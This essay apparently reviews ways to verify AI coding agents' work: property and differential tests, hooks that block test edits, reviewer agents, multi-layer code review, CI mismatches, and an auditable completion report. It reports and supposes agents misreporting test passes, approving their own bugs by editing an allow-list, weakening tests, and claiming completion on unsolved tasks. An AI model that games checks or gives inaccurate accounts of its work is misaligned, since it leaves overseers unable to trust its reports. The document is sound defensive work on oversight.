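
A property test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs that try to break it. When it finds one, it reduces it to the simplest case that still fails. For the parcel-pricing function from earlier, one rule is that a heavier parcel never costs less:

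```python
@given(st.floats(0, 30), st.floats(0, 30))
def test_heavier_never_cheaper(a, b):
    assert shipping_price(min(a, b)) <= shipping_price(max(a, b))
```

This catches a reversed comparison, which makes light parcels cost more than heavy ones. The tool cannot catch `weight >= 10` in place of `weight > 10`, no matter how many inputs it tries, because the price still never falls as weight increases. The rule doesn't specify the weight at which the price should rise.

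Another common property is that a value is unchanged after being saved and read back. Testing this with arbitrary generated values would very probably have exposed the key-value store that recomputed its benchmark data. Osmani likes property tests because the agent does not choose the inputs, so it cannot pick only those that suit its code. But if the agent also writes the property, the property may contain the agent's misreading of the task.

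A differential test runs an old and a new version of a system on the same inputs and compares the results. It suits rewrites, where behaviour should stay the same:

```python
for weight in weights:
    assert new_price(weight) == old_price(weight)
```

The test treats the old system's output as correct, so it preserves any fault the old system has. It can also miss a new bug if the inputs don't trigger it. Suppose the new version contains the `>=` bug and the test draws 1,000 random weights up to 30 kg, recorded to the gram. The chance that at least one is exactly 10 kg is about 3%. A sample of real orders, which Osmani suggests as an alternative, would probably include a 10 kg order, because people like round numbers.

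Osmani also advises ignoring irrelevant differences, such as extra spaces, and keeping a list of approved changes. If the agent can edit that list, it can approve its own bugs.

### Keeping the checks honest

Anthropic's guidance for users includes this rule for Claude's instruction file: "Run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output." In *Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"*, a developer's account of using Claude Code, Martinelli (2026) calls such a rule a wish, because the agent usually but not always follows it. Martinelli prefers hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points in a session, so that the agent has to prove that the checks ran and passed.

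Hooks can also stop an agent from weakening the tests. In its course material, Anthropic recommends committing a test before the fix, then having a hook block any edit to the test files while the agent works. It calls a test that existed before the fix, and that the agent could not rewrite, "proof the bug is gone". But such a test can still be too weak to catch a bad fix. In Gao's Django case, one patch passed a test of this kind without fixing `flush()`.

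A separate agent can compare the report with what happened. Anthropic's *The reviewer* documents a built-in step that rereads Claude's responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran. The step looks for results that Claude said it computed when nothing had run, or values that contradict the file they came from. This addresses false reports, but it would not flag a weak test if Claude accurately reported that the test passed.

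*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes several layers of checks on the team's own changes. Before anyone else sees a change, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter and shows the output, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. After Claude opens a pull request, a shared server runs the required checks, and several agents search for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the author of the change sees only the bugs that pass the vote. The vote reduces false alarms, but it cannot find a bug that every searching agent missed. A classifier then decides, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

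Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The models and the review process may both have improved in those months, so the fall cannot be credited to any one layer. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes than before. The revert count also excludes faults that nobody noticed and faults that someone fixed without reverting the change.

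### Passes that the shared server contradicted

Agents can also report passes in good faith after running the wrong checks. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, draws on five months of running a group of coding agents. On one day, two of them restructured the file that sets what the shared test server (the continuous integration, or CI, server) runs. Both reported that the tests passed, and both pull requests failed on the server within minutes. Some of the project's unit tests read that file and checked for job names that the agents had changed. When Holloran asked the first agent how it had verified the tests, it said it had read only the end of the output.

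More often, the agents had read the output correctly but run something different from the server.

| What the agent ran | What it left out | What then failed |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary linter | The server's check for duplicated and overly complex code | Duplicated lines, in two of seven pull requests in one batch |
| Both linters and all the tests | A type check that includes the test files | A mock of the wrong type |
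| The linter and the tests | The production build | An import path that worked only during development |
| All 3,933 tests on version 24 of Node, which runs JavaScript | The same tests on version 26, which the project specifies | A test that depended on two events falling in different milliseconds |

Holloran now has agents run the same commands as the server, and use the server's version of Node if a failure seems unrelated to their change. They must also paste the exact summary line from the test run, such as `Tests  3933 passed (3933)`, which Holloran can compare with the server's log in about five seconds.

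The pasted line would have helped with the agent that only skimmed its output, but not with any row of the table. In the last row, an agent could truthfully have pasted "3933 passed" and the server would still have reported a failure. Those cases need the first change, which is to run the same checks as the server. Holloran also accepts that an agent could invent the line, but the failures were careless summaries, not deception.

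### A completion report that someone can check

The example below combines Holloran's rules with others from this field. It reports a fix for the parcel that cost too much at exactly 10 kg.

```text
Code:         commit 4f1c9e2, no uncommitted changes
Command:      pytest tests/   (Python 3.13, same as the CI server)
Result:       412 passed in 9.31s
Seen to fail: test_price_at_10_kg, on commit 91ab3d0 before the fix
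              (assert 8 == 5)
Not run:      production build; checkout in a browser
```

The commit identifies the exact version of the code, so a reader can tell whether the agent changed anything after the tests passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long review of research and practice, ties every verdict to the version of the work, the version of the check and the environment in which the check ran. Some checks also need a recorded time. One of Holloran's pull requests passed a security audit at 03:13 and failed it at 03:20 with no change to the code, because somebody had published a new vulnerability in between.

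The exact command lets anyone repeat the run. It would also have shown Holloran that an agent had used `npm run lint`, while the server uses `npm run lint:ci`. The literal result is harder to distort than a summary, and it shows whether the run skipped tests or found none.

The tests counted in "412 passed" could all be unrelated to the bug. The line about an earlier failure rules that out for at least one of them, and `assert 8 == 5` shows that this test failed for the right reason and not because of, say, a missing file. An agent can get this evidence by running the new test on the old code, as Xu and Wu's software did.

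The last line is the easiest to leave out, because a report that everything passed looks complete without it. Here, the reviewer learns from that line that nobody has opened the checkout page since the change. But the agent can't list a requirement it never thought of.

Sometimes the evidence can't be a command and its result, because the agent has to judge something no program can decide, such as whether a set of tests is sufficient for a requirement. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) has the agent save a file with its reasoning and the inputs it relied on. The CI server checks that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input later changes, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. Nothing checks the reasoning itself, although Matsakis suggests having other agents reread it from time to time.

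### Independent evidence and the cost objection

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on whether requiring a report like this reduces the number of wrong changes people accept. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) examined 246 code repositories and 57 publications about the software that surrounds coding agents. About the only proper measurement Zaninotto found was a comparison of eight such systems running the same model on the same 25 tasks. Success rates ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks, some of which could be due to chance. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of verification.

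Jarmak describes better evidence that an agent's word is not enough. Across 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, one of four models submitted work in every one of its runs but solved the task in only 44% of them. Under Jarmak's rule, an agent's own report can mark work as ready for checking but never as complete.

The experiments described earlier support parts of the practice. Xu and Wu's experiment supports running a new test on the buggy code, and BOBA-Bench supports reliably telling an agent when its work is wrong, although only this reliable feedback detectably raised the agents' success.

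It is less clear whether the reviewer should also be a different model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and reported a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). The logs come from one developer and don't show what another review by Claude would have found. Sion and April made that comparison in a small study, and their results favoured a fresh context but showed no further gain from using another company's model.

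Anthropic reports that having a separate grader check Claude's work against a rubric raised success in internal tests on generating structured files. The largest gain was 10 percentage points, and the hardest problems improved most.

This checking takes time and money. Phoenix, in *Put Browser Verification at the End of the Agent Loop*, uses a browser only once the code is stable, because starting servers, logging in and navigating are slow. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

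*The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) directly tested the cost objection in a small study of 64 jobs with two Claude models. Half the jobs required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify in a fixed order, and the other half gave it a command line and let it decide how to work. On ordinary tasks both setups passed everything, and the free setup was 13% to 17% cheaper and 17% to 22% faster. On a task with a 35-second build, the free setup passed all four runs, while the fixed-order setup passed one of four because it stopped every command after 20 seconds.

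The setups also differed in their tools and in how they shortened output, so the extra cost can't be attributed to verification alone. Every ordinary job succeeded with either setup, so a verification step had no mistakes to catch in those tasks. The result is a good reason not to impose a long procedure on small, easy tasks with exact checkers, but it is weak evidence about work where an agent's own tests often miss the fault. The Claude Code team's layers are meant to help with that kind of work. A completion report like the one above adds little work in either case, since it mostly records commands the agent should have run anyway.
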